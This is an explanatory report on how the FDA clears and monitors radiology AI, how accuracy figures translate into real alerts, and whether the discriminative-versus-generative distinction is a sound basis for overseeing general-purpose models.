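# What the postmarket record of medical imaging AI implies for overseeing general-purpose models

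## How radiology AI is cleared, sold and used

Radiology AI is software that analyzes medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms and gives a doctor an alert, a mark on the image, a score or a measurement. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret such images, use it alongside their own reading. In the United States this software counts as a medical device, so a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a product. Once sales begin, both the company and the agency must monitor the product.

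Regulators have let more AI products onto the market in radiology than in any other field. Governments working out how to oversee general-purpose models, such as chat assistants and agents, can draw on the resulting postmarket record, meaning everything publicly known about a product after sale begins. Medical imaging is the nearest large precedent. Whether it is a good one depends partly on what exactly the FDA authorizes and what the software's accuracy figures mean in routine use.

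The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices that companies may market in the United States. The version of September 4, 2026 has 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a life-sciences consultancy. Of those entries, 42 date from before 2016 and 335 from 2025 alone. Radiology accounted for 1,104 of the 1,451 devices listed at the end of 2025, or 76 percent. Its share of decisions in the first half of 2026 was about the same, which suggests that the list now has roughly 1,200 radiology devices.

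The FDA has cautioned that its list of AI-enabled devices is not exhaustive, and it adds devices retroactively, so two counts for the same date can differ by a hundred or more. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 listed devices and found that about a quarter combined software with physical equipment, so not every entry is a stand-alone program. An entry shows that a device may be sold, but not how many hospitals, if any, use it.

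### From training scans to an alert

Some radiology AI programs flag bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. Such bleeding can kill within hours, and in a busy department the scan that shows it may wait behind dozens of routine ones.

A developer of such a program typically starts by collecting many thousands of old head scans from hospitals. Radiologists label each scan "bleeding" or "no bleeding", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. (A model that predicts a label from an input is called a discriminative model.) The developer sets aside other scans for testing, ideally from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training. A panel of radiologists usually decides what each test scan shows, and the developer treats their verdict, called the reference standard, as the truth when scoring the software.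 The reference standard can be wrong, since experts disagree about faint or very small bleeds.

The model gives each scan a score, for example between 0 and 1. Someone must choose the operating threshold, the score at which the program raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but also produces more false alarms. Because the scores of healthy and bleeding scans overlap, no threshold eliminates both missed bleeds and false alarms, so choosing one requires judging which error does more harm.

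At a given threshold, the program's sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Suppose both are 90 percent and 100 of the next 1,000 head scans at a hospital show bleeding.

| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No alert | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

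The program finds 90 of the 100 bleeds and misses 10. Among the 900 healthy scans it is right about 810 and raises a false alarm on 90. So of its 180 alerts, half are wrong, although anyone reading the brochure would see "90 percent" twice. The share of flagged cases that really have the disease is the positive predictive value, here 50 percent. As a formula, with *p* for the share of scans that show bleeding:

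positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The *p* in that formula depends on the hospital and its patients. At a clinic where only 20 scans in 1,000 show bleeding, the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, gives 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so fewer than one alert in six is right. In a trauma center where 300 in 1,000 show bleeding, nearly four in five are right. Buyers often have to do this arithmetic themselves. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices and found a positive predictive value in 43.

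Moving the threshold also changes the table. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 95 percent and cut specificity to 80 percent, the first hospital would miss 5 bleeds instead of 10 and get 180 false alarms instead of 90. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the doctors do with an alert.

### Intended use, and what kind of help the software gives

Before applying to the FDA, the maker of a device must state its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients it is for. The FDA judges the device on that use, which is often very specific. Imaging Technology News' *Pediatric Bone Imaging Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) describes BoneXpert, which estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from a hand X-ray. The FDA cleared it to help pediatric radiologists assess bone age by one named method in patients aged 2 to 21. Using it on knee X-rays would fall outside the intended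 use, even if it worked well on them.

BoneXpert takes measurements, while most other radiology products triage cases, detect abnormalities or diagnose disease. The FDA regulates triage, detection and diagnosis products as separate types, even when their underlying models are similar.

Triage software affects how soon a doctor looks at a scan. It sends a notification or moves the scan up the list, and the radiologist then reads the images as usual. The head CT program would usually be in this group. The group also includes a2z-Abdo-Triage, which flags ten suspected findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and was cleared by the FDA in September 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio*, 2026).

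Detection software, or computer-aided detection (CADe), points to a place on the image. It is the oldest kind in radiology, dating from 1998 with ImageChecker, the earliest radiology device on the FDA's list. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* lists programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. Diagnostic software assesses a finding, for instance by scoring how likely a lump is to be cancerous. Some products do both, and the FDA has a separate category for them.

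These distinctions matter because the consequences of the ten missed bleeds in the table depend on what the program is used for. If it only does triage, a missed scan keeps its old place in the queue and a radiologist still reads it. The patient loses the benefit of a faster reading, and the radiologist, seeing no alert, may look less carefully. If a company sold the same model, with the same accuracy, for sending patients home without a radiologist's reading, ten people in every thousand scanned would leave the hospital with undetected bleeding in their skulls.

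Testing also has to match how the product is used. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA has insisted a company cannot evaluate a detection product and a diagnostic product by the same methods. In a detection test, the software must find the suspicious spot by itself. In a test of purely diagnostic software, a doctor has already picked out the spot, and the test checks whether the software's score separates dangerous spots from harmless ones.

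### Three routes to market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need (FDA notice, Federal Register, 2025). For class I, the general rules that apply to all devices are enough. Class II devices also need "special controls", such as performance standards or particular tests. Class III devices support life or could do serious harm, and they need premarket approval because general and special controls do not give enough assurance. A device of a kind that was not on sale before May 28, 1976 falls into class III automatically, whatever its risk, until the FDA decides otherwise.

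Nearly all radiology AI avoids class III through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the device law. The company names a "predicate", a device already legally on the market, and tries to show that its own product is substantially equivalent. To qualify, the new device must have the same intended use, and its technology must either be the same or differ only in ways that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. For the head CT program, the obvious predicate is another company's triage software for bleeding. The company submits a product description and test results, and the FDA clears the device if it agrees that the two products are equivalent. IntuitionLabs puts the median time from submission to clearance at 142 days for AI devices in 2025.

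Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 877 were cleared through 510(k). Comparison with a predicate can replace much of the direct evidence a company would otherwise need. The company does not have to show that patients fare better with its product than without it, and according to Lunde (2026), only 3 of 1,357 cleared AI medical devices were tested on patient outcomes. The predicate does not have to contain AI. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the AI devices with a 510(k) clearance descend from devices without AI.

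A company whose device carries low to moderate risk and has no predicate can ask the FDA for De Novo classification. The FDA reviews the device on its own merits and, if satisfied, creates a new device type and sets rules for it. Later companies can use that device as a predicate and go through 510(k). Windecker and colleagues found 22 De Novo devices.

In September 2022, Caption Health requested De Novo classification for software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA granted the request in February 2023, and its *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) added the new device type to the agency's regulations in June 2026. Any company that sells this type of software must describe the training data and how they were annotated. It must also test the software on independent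 data that include enough cases from important patient subgroups and scanner types to estimate performance for each. The label must state which patients the company validated the device for, what expertise users need, which equipment is compatible, and in what situations the device may fail.

Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The company cannot rely on a predicate and typically has to supply clinical evidence for its own device. Windecker and colleagues found two devices approved this way among their 903. Strictly speaking, only such devices are "FDA-approved", although journalists and vendors use the phrase for everything on the list.

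Companies that make software will want to change it after it is cleared. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new 510(k). Final FDA guidance issued at the end of 2024 describes an alternative for AI devices, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes in its original application the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without applying again. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

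Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, petitioned the FDA to let a company that already held a suitable clearance sell further triage, detection and diagnostic products without a new 510(k), provided the company monitored them after sale, trained users and published information about them. The FDA refused in April 2026. Carey's account of the decision gives two reasons that bear on any proposal to replace checks before sale with checks after it. One clearance is weak evidence that a company will develop its next product competently. Under one product code, the FDA had put every application it eventually cleared over several years on hold, in each case partly over performance testing, and many of the applicants had earlier authorizations. The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. For example, when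 a program flags a spot on a mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell whether the flag is right without a biopsy.

The FDA confirmed the refusal in a final order in September 2026. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) summarizes for Taiwanese readers the FDA's position that monitoring after sale remains a second line of defense and cannot replace review beforehand.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must maintain a quality system and report to the FDA any death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, as well as any malfunction that could lead to one. If the device does not comply with the rules, the manufacturer corrects or removes it. The FDA classes this as a recall, even when the correction is a software update.

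### Purchase and daily use

Clearance allows a company to sell its software, but cost often deters hospitals from buying it. IntuitionLabs cites trade reporting from mid-2024 that Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, had assigned payment to only about ten AI devices. Where no insurer pays extra for the software, a hospital has to pay the license fee from its own budget and justify it by faster treatment or saved staff time.

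This is changing for some products. *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools* (Yesil, 2026) describes two newly cleared programs from Qure.ai that look for lung nodules and for calcium in the heart's arteries on routine chest CT scans. Both fit existing Medicare billing codes. Yesil takes this to mean that the payment barrier for such software has collapsed. That seems too strong, because a code lets a hospital submit a bill but doesn't determine how much or how reliably the hospital will be paid.

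Suppose the hospital does buy the head CT program. Its technicians connect the software to the system that stores and distributes images. Each new head scan then goes to the program as well as to the radiologists' worklist, and within a few minutes the program either raises an alert or does nothing. A radiologist who gets an alert opens the scan early, decides whether there is blood, and phones the emergency department if there is. At 40 head scans a day, the 1,000 scans in the table take 25 days. That works out at about seven alerts a day, three or four of them false, and a missed bleed every two or three days. Staff soon learn the false alarm rate from experience, but misses are much harder to notice because the program gives no alert.

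How much of American radiology works like this is uncertain. Harrison.ai, in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, says that AI assists with only around 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, and blames regulation for the difference. The company was campaigning for lighter rules at the time, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure. The payment problem is at least as plausible an explanation. Still, many products can be cleared without being used much, so a small number of reported failures may reflect limited use rather than safety.

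### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chat assistant or agent, can do many tasks that its developer did not specify individually. Such models are usually foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and which they or others can use to build narrower products. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) noted in its comments on the Harrison.ai petition that these models can perform a broad range of tasks with little training for any particular one. The FDA can still clear a narrow product built on a broad model. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency cleared a product that uses a foundation model to find suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The agency could treat it as ordinary detection software because DeepHealth sells it for that one job.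 A chat assistant has no such job when the developer releases it, and users then choose what to do with it. The same model may draft a lease, repair a spreadsheet and explain a head CT report to a patient's relative. The developer could declare an intended use such as "general assistance", but that phrase would not identify any patients, required expertise or predicate, and testers could not use it to decide which cases to collect or what to count as a miss.

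## Discriminative and generative models, and the argument built on the difference

Engineers would call the head CT program a discriminative model and the chat assistant a generative one. A common argument is that medical imaging AI is discriminative and has proved reliable, that generative models fail in ways imaging AI does not, and that regulators should therefore be stricter with generative models. This argument depends a lot on whether "generative" is used in its technical or everyday sense.

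### The statistical definitions

Write *x* for the input, say a head scan, and *y* for the label, "bleeding" or "no bleeding". A discriminative classifier learns *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the scan, or simply a direct rule from scans to labels. A generative classifier learns the joint probability *p*(*x*, *y*), which describes how often each combination of scan and label occurs. In practice it learns how common each label is, *p*(*y*), and what scans with that label look like, *p*(*x*|*y*). It then classifies a new scan by Bayes' rule:

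*p*(bleeding|*x*) = *p*(*x*|bleeding) × *p*(bleeding) / [*p*(*x*|bleeding) × *p*(bleeding) + *p*(*x*|no bleeding) × *p*(no bleeding)]

The formula for positive predictive value is the same rule, with an alert in place of the scan.

Suppose two classifiers predict bleeding from a single feature of a scan, whether it contains a bright patch. Of 1,000 old scans, 100 show bleeding, and 80 of those have a patch. Of the 900 healthy scans, 45 have one. The generative classifier estimates that patches appear in 80 percent of bleeding scans and 5 percent of healthy ones, and that 10 percent of scans show bleeding. It then uses these estimates to calculate a 64 percent chance of bleeding when there is a patch. The discriminative classifier looks only at the 125 scans with a patch, 80 of which are labeled "bleeding", and also gets 64 percent. Real scans contain millions of numbers, so neither method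 can count every possible image. Both have to simplify, and because they simplify different things, their answers differ.

The generative classifier can also create new scans. Given the label "bleeding", it includes a patch in each scan with 80 percent probability. A model that learns without labels estimates only *p*(*x*), the probability of each possible image or text, and can produce new examples in the same way.

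Modeling whole head scans looks like wasted effort for classification, because a program must learn about skull shape and headrests, which have nothing to do with bleeding. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised against solving a more general problem on the way to a specific one, and by 2001 most researchers agreed that discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) tested that consensus by comparing two simple methods, logistic regression (discriminative) and naive Bayes (generative). Both separate the classes with a linear boundary, so the comparison isolates the effect of how they learn.

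Ng and Jordan showed that with unlimited training data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it converges on the best linear boundary available and naive Bayes may settle on a worse one. But naive Bayes can need far fewer examples to get close to its own best performance. If each case has *n* features, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to *n*, while naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log *n*, provided that most of the features carry some information about the label. Naive Bayes, the generative method, can therefore be more accurate until there is enough data for logistic regression to overtake it. Ng and Jordan found support for this pattern in experiments on 15 public datasets.

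Neither type proved more reliable in general. The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases, which is rarely true at a hospital that has just bought a product.

### The everyday meaning

Outside statistics, a generative model is one that produces content. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA defined generative AI as models that emulate the structure and characteristics of input data to generate "derived synthetic content", such as images, audio or text (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency's 2024 briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, used nearly the same words and contrasted such models with ones that mainly find patterns to make accurate predictions.

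The everyday definition of a generative model depends on what the software produces, whereas the statistical one depends on which probability it estimates. A model can therefore be generative under one definition but not the other. A naive Bayes spam filter is generative in the statistical sense, although it only labels email as spam or not. A network that sharpens blurry images produces content, but it estimates an output from an input, as a discriminative model does. Debates about regulation nearly always use the everyday definition.

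### Four properties that travel together

People who contrast discriminative and generative models usually mean several differences at once. In *Narrow vs Generative AI*, a 2024 presentation to the FDA, the radiologist Keith Dreyer, chief science officer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, described traditional neural networks as deterministic, narrow and limited to retrieval, and large language models as probabilistic, generative and capable of emergent behavior. The FDA briefing likewise called non-generative models "generally considered reproducible". It noted that generative products may give varying outputs for the same input and that one underlying model may serve many tasks. Such lists combine four properties that can occur separately: the training objective, the range of possible outputs, whether repeated runs give the same output, and the number of tasks.

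The training objective is the quantity that the developer tries to improve during training, such as the accuracy of predicted labels or the likelihood of whole images. It may influence which mistakes a product makes, but hospitals never see it, and no one can infer a failure rate from it.

The range of outputs matters much more to a tester. If a program either raises an alert or doesn't, every result falls into one of the four cells of a table like the one for the head CT program. A program that drafts reports can mention a fracture that isn't there, put a real one on the wrong side, or describe it correctly and recommend the wrong follow-up. Someone has to decide how to count each of these errors. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's concern that methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to sample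 properly.

Whether a language model's output varies between runs often depends on a setting. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the surrounding software either takes the most probable one or draws one at random. Random drawing makes testing more laborious because each case needs several runs. But people easily mistake reproducibility for accuracy. A head CT program that misses a small bleed will miss it again on the same scan, so running the scan twice would only give a hospital misplaced confidence in the result.

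The number of tasks a model performs determines whether its maker can state a testable intended use. This number is largely independent of the other three properties. For example, a company could sell a model only for drafting reports on one kind of scan, which would be a single, well-defined job even though the output is open-ended text.

### Hard cases

Several existing kinds of software have some of these properties and lack others.

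| Software | Training objective | Possible outputs | Repeated runs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT triage | Label, given a scan | Alert or no alert | Same | One |
| MRI reconstruction network | Full image, given partial scanner data | Any image | Usually the same | One |
| DeepHealth's chest X-ray detector | Broad training on X-rays, adapted for detection | Marks for four categories of finding | Normally the same | One, on a base meant for more |
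| Vision-language model limited to "yes" or "no" | Next word, given images and text | Two words | Same, if it takes the likelier word | As many as there are questions |
| Chat assistant | Next word, then further training | Any text | Usually vary | Many |

An MRI scan is slow because the scanner has to collect many measurements. The scan can be shortened by collecting fewer measurements and using a neural network to reconstruct the full picture. Developers commonly train these networks on pairs of incomplete and complete scans. Statistically, this is close to discriminative learning, with an image in place of the label, but the output is still synthetic content, and a radiologist will base a diagnosis on it. Newer reconstruction methods may use diffusion models, which build an image step by step from random noise and can produce a slightly different picture on each run.

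DeepHealth's detector is unusual mainly in how it was trained. According to Imaging Technology News, the company trained the underlying model broadly, on large volumes of chest X-rays, so that the company could add new findings faster later. The cleared product marks suspected nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the center of the chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. Broad training often includes a generative exercise, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, but a tester would score the marks the same way whether or not DeepHealth's training included one.

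A vision-language model takes images and text together and normally answers in free text. A developer can turn it into a discriminative classifier by showing it a head scan, asking whether there is bleeding, and having the software compare only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The developer can then apply a threshold to the resulting score, and testers can measure sensitivity and specificity in the usual way. The model remains general only in that someone can change the question. Rewording it might shift the answers, and if someone asks about a fracture instead, the bleeding test provides no evidence of how well the model will do.

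The language model itself is an awkward case for the statistical definitions. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), each given the ones before:

*p*(text) = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2 | token 1) × *p*(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product is a generative model of text. Yet each factor has the form *p*(*y*|*x*), with the preceding text as the input and the vocabulary as a very long list of labels, and developers train the model with the same loss function they use for classifiers. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) points out that people currently use language models discriminatively for tasks such as code completion and reasoning, by supplying a context and asking for the answer that goes with it.

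### Devices that already generate data

If "generative" means producing content, some generative devices have been on the American market for years. In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,016 FDA authorizations by what the AI does. They found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data, none of them with a large language model. Carey's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* reports that the authorizations run to December 2024 and cover 736 separate devices, since a company may obtain several authorizations for successive versions of one device. Of these devices, 85.6 percent analyze data, which leaves about 106 that generate it.

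The generating group consists of image enhancement, synthetic data and guidance for staff acquiring images. Few people would call the guidance generative AI, so probably somewhat fewer than 106 devices produce images or other content. The analysis group is also less uniform than the head CT example might suggest. Only 12.9 percent of its devices do triage, while 65 percent measure something or locate and outline a structure. An outline can take any shape, so many of the group's outputs are not labels from a short list.

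MedTech Dive nevertheless reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told the outlet that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. Both counts can be right only if the government means something narrower than its published definition, because software that learns the structure of medical images and outputs a new image would seem to satisfy that definition. Officials appear to have in mind products like those that Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary are developing to interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. The FDA has given these products a "breakthrough" designation, which offers priority in review but not permission to sell.

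UpDoc is a difficult case even under the narrower meaning. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025 to help people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. According to the FDA decision summary, patients can enter their readings by voice or text and receive instructions under a treatment plan. The company advertises the app as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm commentary, explains that the language model conducts the conversation while a fixed algorithm works out the dose, and that the FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. The department's statement is correct if the conversation does not count as an essential part of the device. That is debatable under the working definition in the 2024 briefing, which covers devices where generative methods are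 "integral to the device's output or functionality", because patients can report their readings by talking to the model.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Cleared imaging AI is discriminative.
2. Cleared imaging AI has proved reliable.
3. Generative models fail in ways that cleared imaging AI does not.
4. Therefore the type of model should decide how strict oversight is.

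The parts of this argument are easier to find than the whole argument. In slides, Dreyer contrasts narrow devices with generative ones and places the generative ones higher on a scale of risk. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that generative devices may introduce "unique risks" compared with traditional software and other AI devices. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer with Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency openly acknowledged a "totally different beast" in the paper. A form of the argument's conclusion appears in work that the FDA paper discusses. Eglovitch reports that researchers in two recent studies judged generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for current device regulation, and proposed a system modeled on medical training, with licensing examinations and supervised practice.

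Singh and colleagues found about a hundred cleared devices that produce content, which counts against the claim that cleared imaging AI is discriminative. It is fair to say that cleared imaging AI is mostly discriminative, but then any good record belongs partly to image-generating software. If that software's record is as good as that of the other devices, this is evidence against treating generation as what makes a model dangerous.

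The claim about reliability can be tested by measurement. It would be weakened if independent studies of cleared products, at hospitals that had no part in developing them, found sensitivity or specificity well below the figures submitted to the FDA. It would gain support if those figures held up across many hospitals and several years. Harrison.ai's petition relied on a version of the claim. Dreyer, who might seem like an ally, does not share this confidence. A companion set of his slides shows accuracy at a series of hospitals under the heading "Pre-market testing is not enough". The hospitals are unnamed, so the chart only illustrates the concern and can't be used to measure the problem. The same slides give the amount of monitoring in the era of narrow AI as "none". If that is roughly right, the shortage of known failures is weak evidence of reliability, because few people were in a position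 to notice failures.

The claim about distinctive failures is stronger when the outputs are open-ended. The FDA's 2024 briefing describes hallucinations, false content that may look authentic to the user, as a particular problem where accuracy is critical. A report-writing model can invent an operation that the patient never had, which DeepHealth's detector cannot do. The detector can still make a false statement about the patient by marking a nodule in a healthy lung, but testers have a category for that error and may have none for the invented operation. Evidence that discriminative models are just as prone to confident, hard-to-spot errors would weaken the claim, as would evidence that generative models do no worse on the same task with the same inputs. Experiments of the second kind already exist for generative models in the statistical sense.

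### Generative classifiers and misleading cues

A discriminative model can learn a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. If a hospital scans its emergency patients on one machine, traces of that machine in the image will help predict bleeding there, but not at a hospital with different machines. Li and colleagues suspected that generative classifiers would be less vulnerable. A discriminative model can stop learning once the shortcut gives it confident, correct answers on most training cases. A generative classifier has to account for the entire image, so it must also learn the features that matter.

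For images, they trained a diffusion model to remove noise from a picture, given the picture's label. To classify a new image, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise once under each possible label, and repeated this with different noise. They predicted the label that gave the smallest average error. For text, they put a label at the start of each passage and chose the label that made the passage most probable. They trained all the models from scratch, so no method benefited from extra data, and compared accuracy on familiar data with accuracy on shifted data. Shifted data came from a new source, from the group of cases where the shortcut misleads, or both.

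| Test (accuracy in percent) | Discriminative, familiar | Discriminative, shifted | Generative, familiar | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| Birds against misleading backgrounds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| Hair color in photographs of faces | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Satellite images, later dates and weakest region | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
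| Toxic online comments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The tissue slides are the closest to radiology. The models were trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from a fourth, where the generative classifier made fewer than half as many errors as the standard discriminative one. The advantage varied across datasets. On hair color, a discriminative method that rebalances the training data reached 68.9 percent on the shifted cases, nearly matching the generative classifier. On the online comments, the generative classifier was more robust to the shift but about 11 points less accurate on familiar data.

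Li and colleagues also used the comments to train a discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label. Its accuracy on the hardest group was 35.4 percent, against 35.7 percent without the extra training and 61.4 percent for the generative classifier of the same design. The improvement came from classifying through *p*(*x*|*y*), not from learning to generate text. This matters for foundation models because many of them learn to model data in general before they learn a particular task. A chat assistant that reads a case and gives a diagnosis is estimating *p*(*y*|*x*), so these results are no reason to expect it to resist shortcuts.

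Li and colleagues also found conditions under which the advantage disappears. In a simulation with one genuine feature, one shortcut that was right 90 percent of the time, and many irrelevant features, a simple generative method ignored the shortcut almost entirely after as few as 16 examples. Logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it was trained on thousands. But when the researchers made the genuine feature four times as variable, logistic regression did better on both familiar and shifted cases. Signs of disease in medical images vary a great deal between patients, so it is hard to predict which method would do better on a given radiology task. Diffusion classifiers are also currently too slow for most practical uses because they must process each image many times for every label.

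So the blanket claim that generative models are more fragile than discriminative ones is false for models that are generative in the statistical sense, at least on these tests. The claim remains open for models that are generative in the everyday sense, such as systems that write reports or produce images, and the relevant evidence is their measured errors.

### From model type to strictness

Even if all three premises were true, it would not follow that model type should decide how strict oversight is. The head CT program's misses do far more harm if it replaces the radiologist than if it only reorders the worklist, although the model is the same.

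Dreyer comes close to this position. In his closing slides, he proposes the same controls for all healthcare AI, narrow and generative: performance tests, validation at each site and monitoring, applied according to an assessment of risk. He also lists four conditions that would make a generative device low-risk, which are fixed instructions, input data that the user can see, a user who is expert in that data, and monitored use. All four describe how people deploy the model. The FDA takes a similar approach in its discussion paper. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". As Innolitics reads the paper, the evidence a company must supply would depend on how independently the software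 acts and how bad a wrong output could be.

The best argument for using model type is that it is a simple proxy for harm, which regulators cannot observe in advance. Even a crude category would be useful if it tracked harm. Evidence that generative products cause more harm than discriminative ones with the same use and user would support the proxy, while evidence that harm varies more within each type than between them would undermine it. But the hard cases suggest that the category would be difficult to apply and easy to escape. A developer could restrict a vision-language model to answering "yes" or "no", or put a fixed algorithm behind a conversational front end, and then dispute the label.

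How open-ended a product's outputs are and how many tasks it performs look like better bases for a rule, because they affect how much testing before sale can cover. Such a rule would treat DeepHealth's product as the detector it is and would direct attention to the MRI reconstruction network, which a rule about chatbots would miss.

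## Validation: what is tested before clearance

The claim that cleared imaging AI has proved reliable depends first on how companies tested it before selling it. A figure such as "90 percent sensitivity" may come from a quick test on old scans or from a trial that took years, and buyers often cannot tell which.

### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest test is to run the program on archived scans that already have a reference standard and count the hits, misses and false alarms. It can cover thousands of cases without affecting any patient's care. For example, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography program on images from past screening in Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, against 87.1 percent for the older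 one. For cancers found between screenings, the two versions were nearly equal, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent.

A standalone test measures how often the device's output agrees with the reference standard on the test images. Accuracy may differ at a hospital that contributed none of those images. The test also leaves out the radiologist, who may ignore a correct alert or believe a false one.

In a reader study, several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, and the researchers compare their accuracy. The FDA's rule for detection software, available in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, requires evidence that the device improves reader performance in the intended patients, though it also lists standalone tests and side-by-side comparisons as acceptable methods where they apply. A similar requirement for software that helps diagnose suspected cancer appears in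 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a reader study of older mammography software. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that had been judged negative at screening, 31 of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. With the software, the radiologists detected the cancer in 42.1 percent of readings, up from 32.2 percent, and wrongly recalled healthy women in 23.9 percent, up from 16.9 percent. That is two extra false recalls for each extra cancer detected, which looks like a good trade-off.

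But a quarter of the women in that test had cancer, compared with perhaps 5 in 1,000 in a screening program. If the test's percentages held in screening, the software would find one more cancer for roughly every 2,000 women screened and cause about 140 more false recalls. The calculation is crude, since every cancer in the test was one that screening had missed. Still, it shows how a test set with a high share of cancers can make a product look more useful than it would be in practice. Radiologists may also read differently in a test because they know their errors won't harm anyone.

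In a prospective study, researchers plan the comparison first and then collect results from patients as they arrive at the clinic. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading did better than ordinary double reading. Prospective studies include disease at its usual frequency, and they can reveal practical problems that tests on archived images cannot, such as alerts that arrive too late.

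Isolating a program's effect is often difficult. ScreenTrustCAD could compare readings of the same mammogram, but many hospitals can only compare the year before installation with the year after. If they find more cancers in the second year, the cause could be the program, a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

Randomized trials deal with this by letting chance decide which patients get the AI-supported reading. With enough patients, the groups will be alike in other respects. If researchers count deaths, strokes or other outcomes that matter to patients, they can show whether the software leaves people better off. Many randomized trials measure only accuracy or reading time, so they can't show this. A trial also tests one version of a product in one workflow, and Lunde and colleagues point out that developers may have replaced that version by the time the trial ends.

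### What companies make public

Windecker and colleagues looked for clinical performance studies in the FDA's public files on their 903 devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. They found a study for 505 devices (56 percent) and an explicit statement that there had been none for 218 (24 percent). For the other 180 (20 percent), the files gave no information either way. The 505 studies had these designs:

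| Design of the reported study | Devices | Share of 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 259 | 51.3% |
| Retrospective | 193 | 38.2% |
| Prospective, not randomized | 41 | 8.1% |
| Randomized | 12 | 2.4% |

Of the 246 studies with a stated design, 78 percent were retrospective, meaning that the data existed before the study. This category can include reader studies as well as tests of the software alone. Only 183 of the 505 devices had a published sensitivity, and only 176 had a published specificity. So for most devices, a hospital could not fill in a table like the one for the head CT program, even if it knew how common the disease was among its patients.

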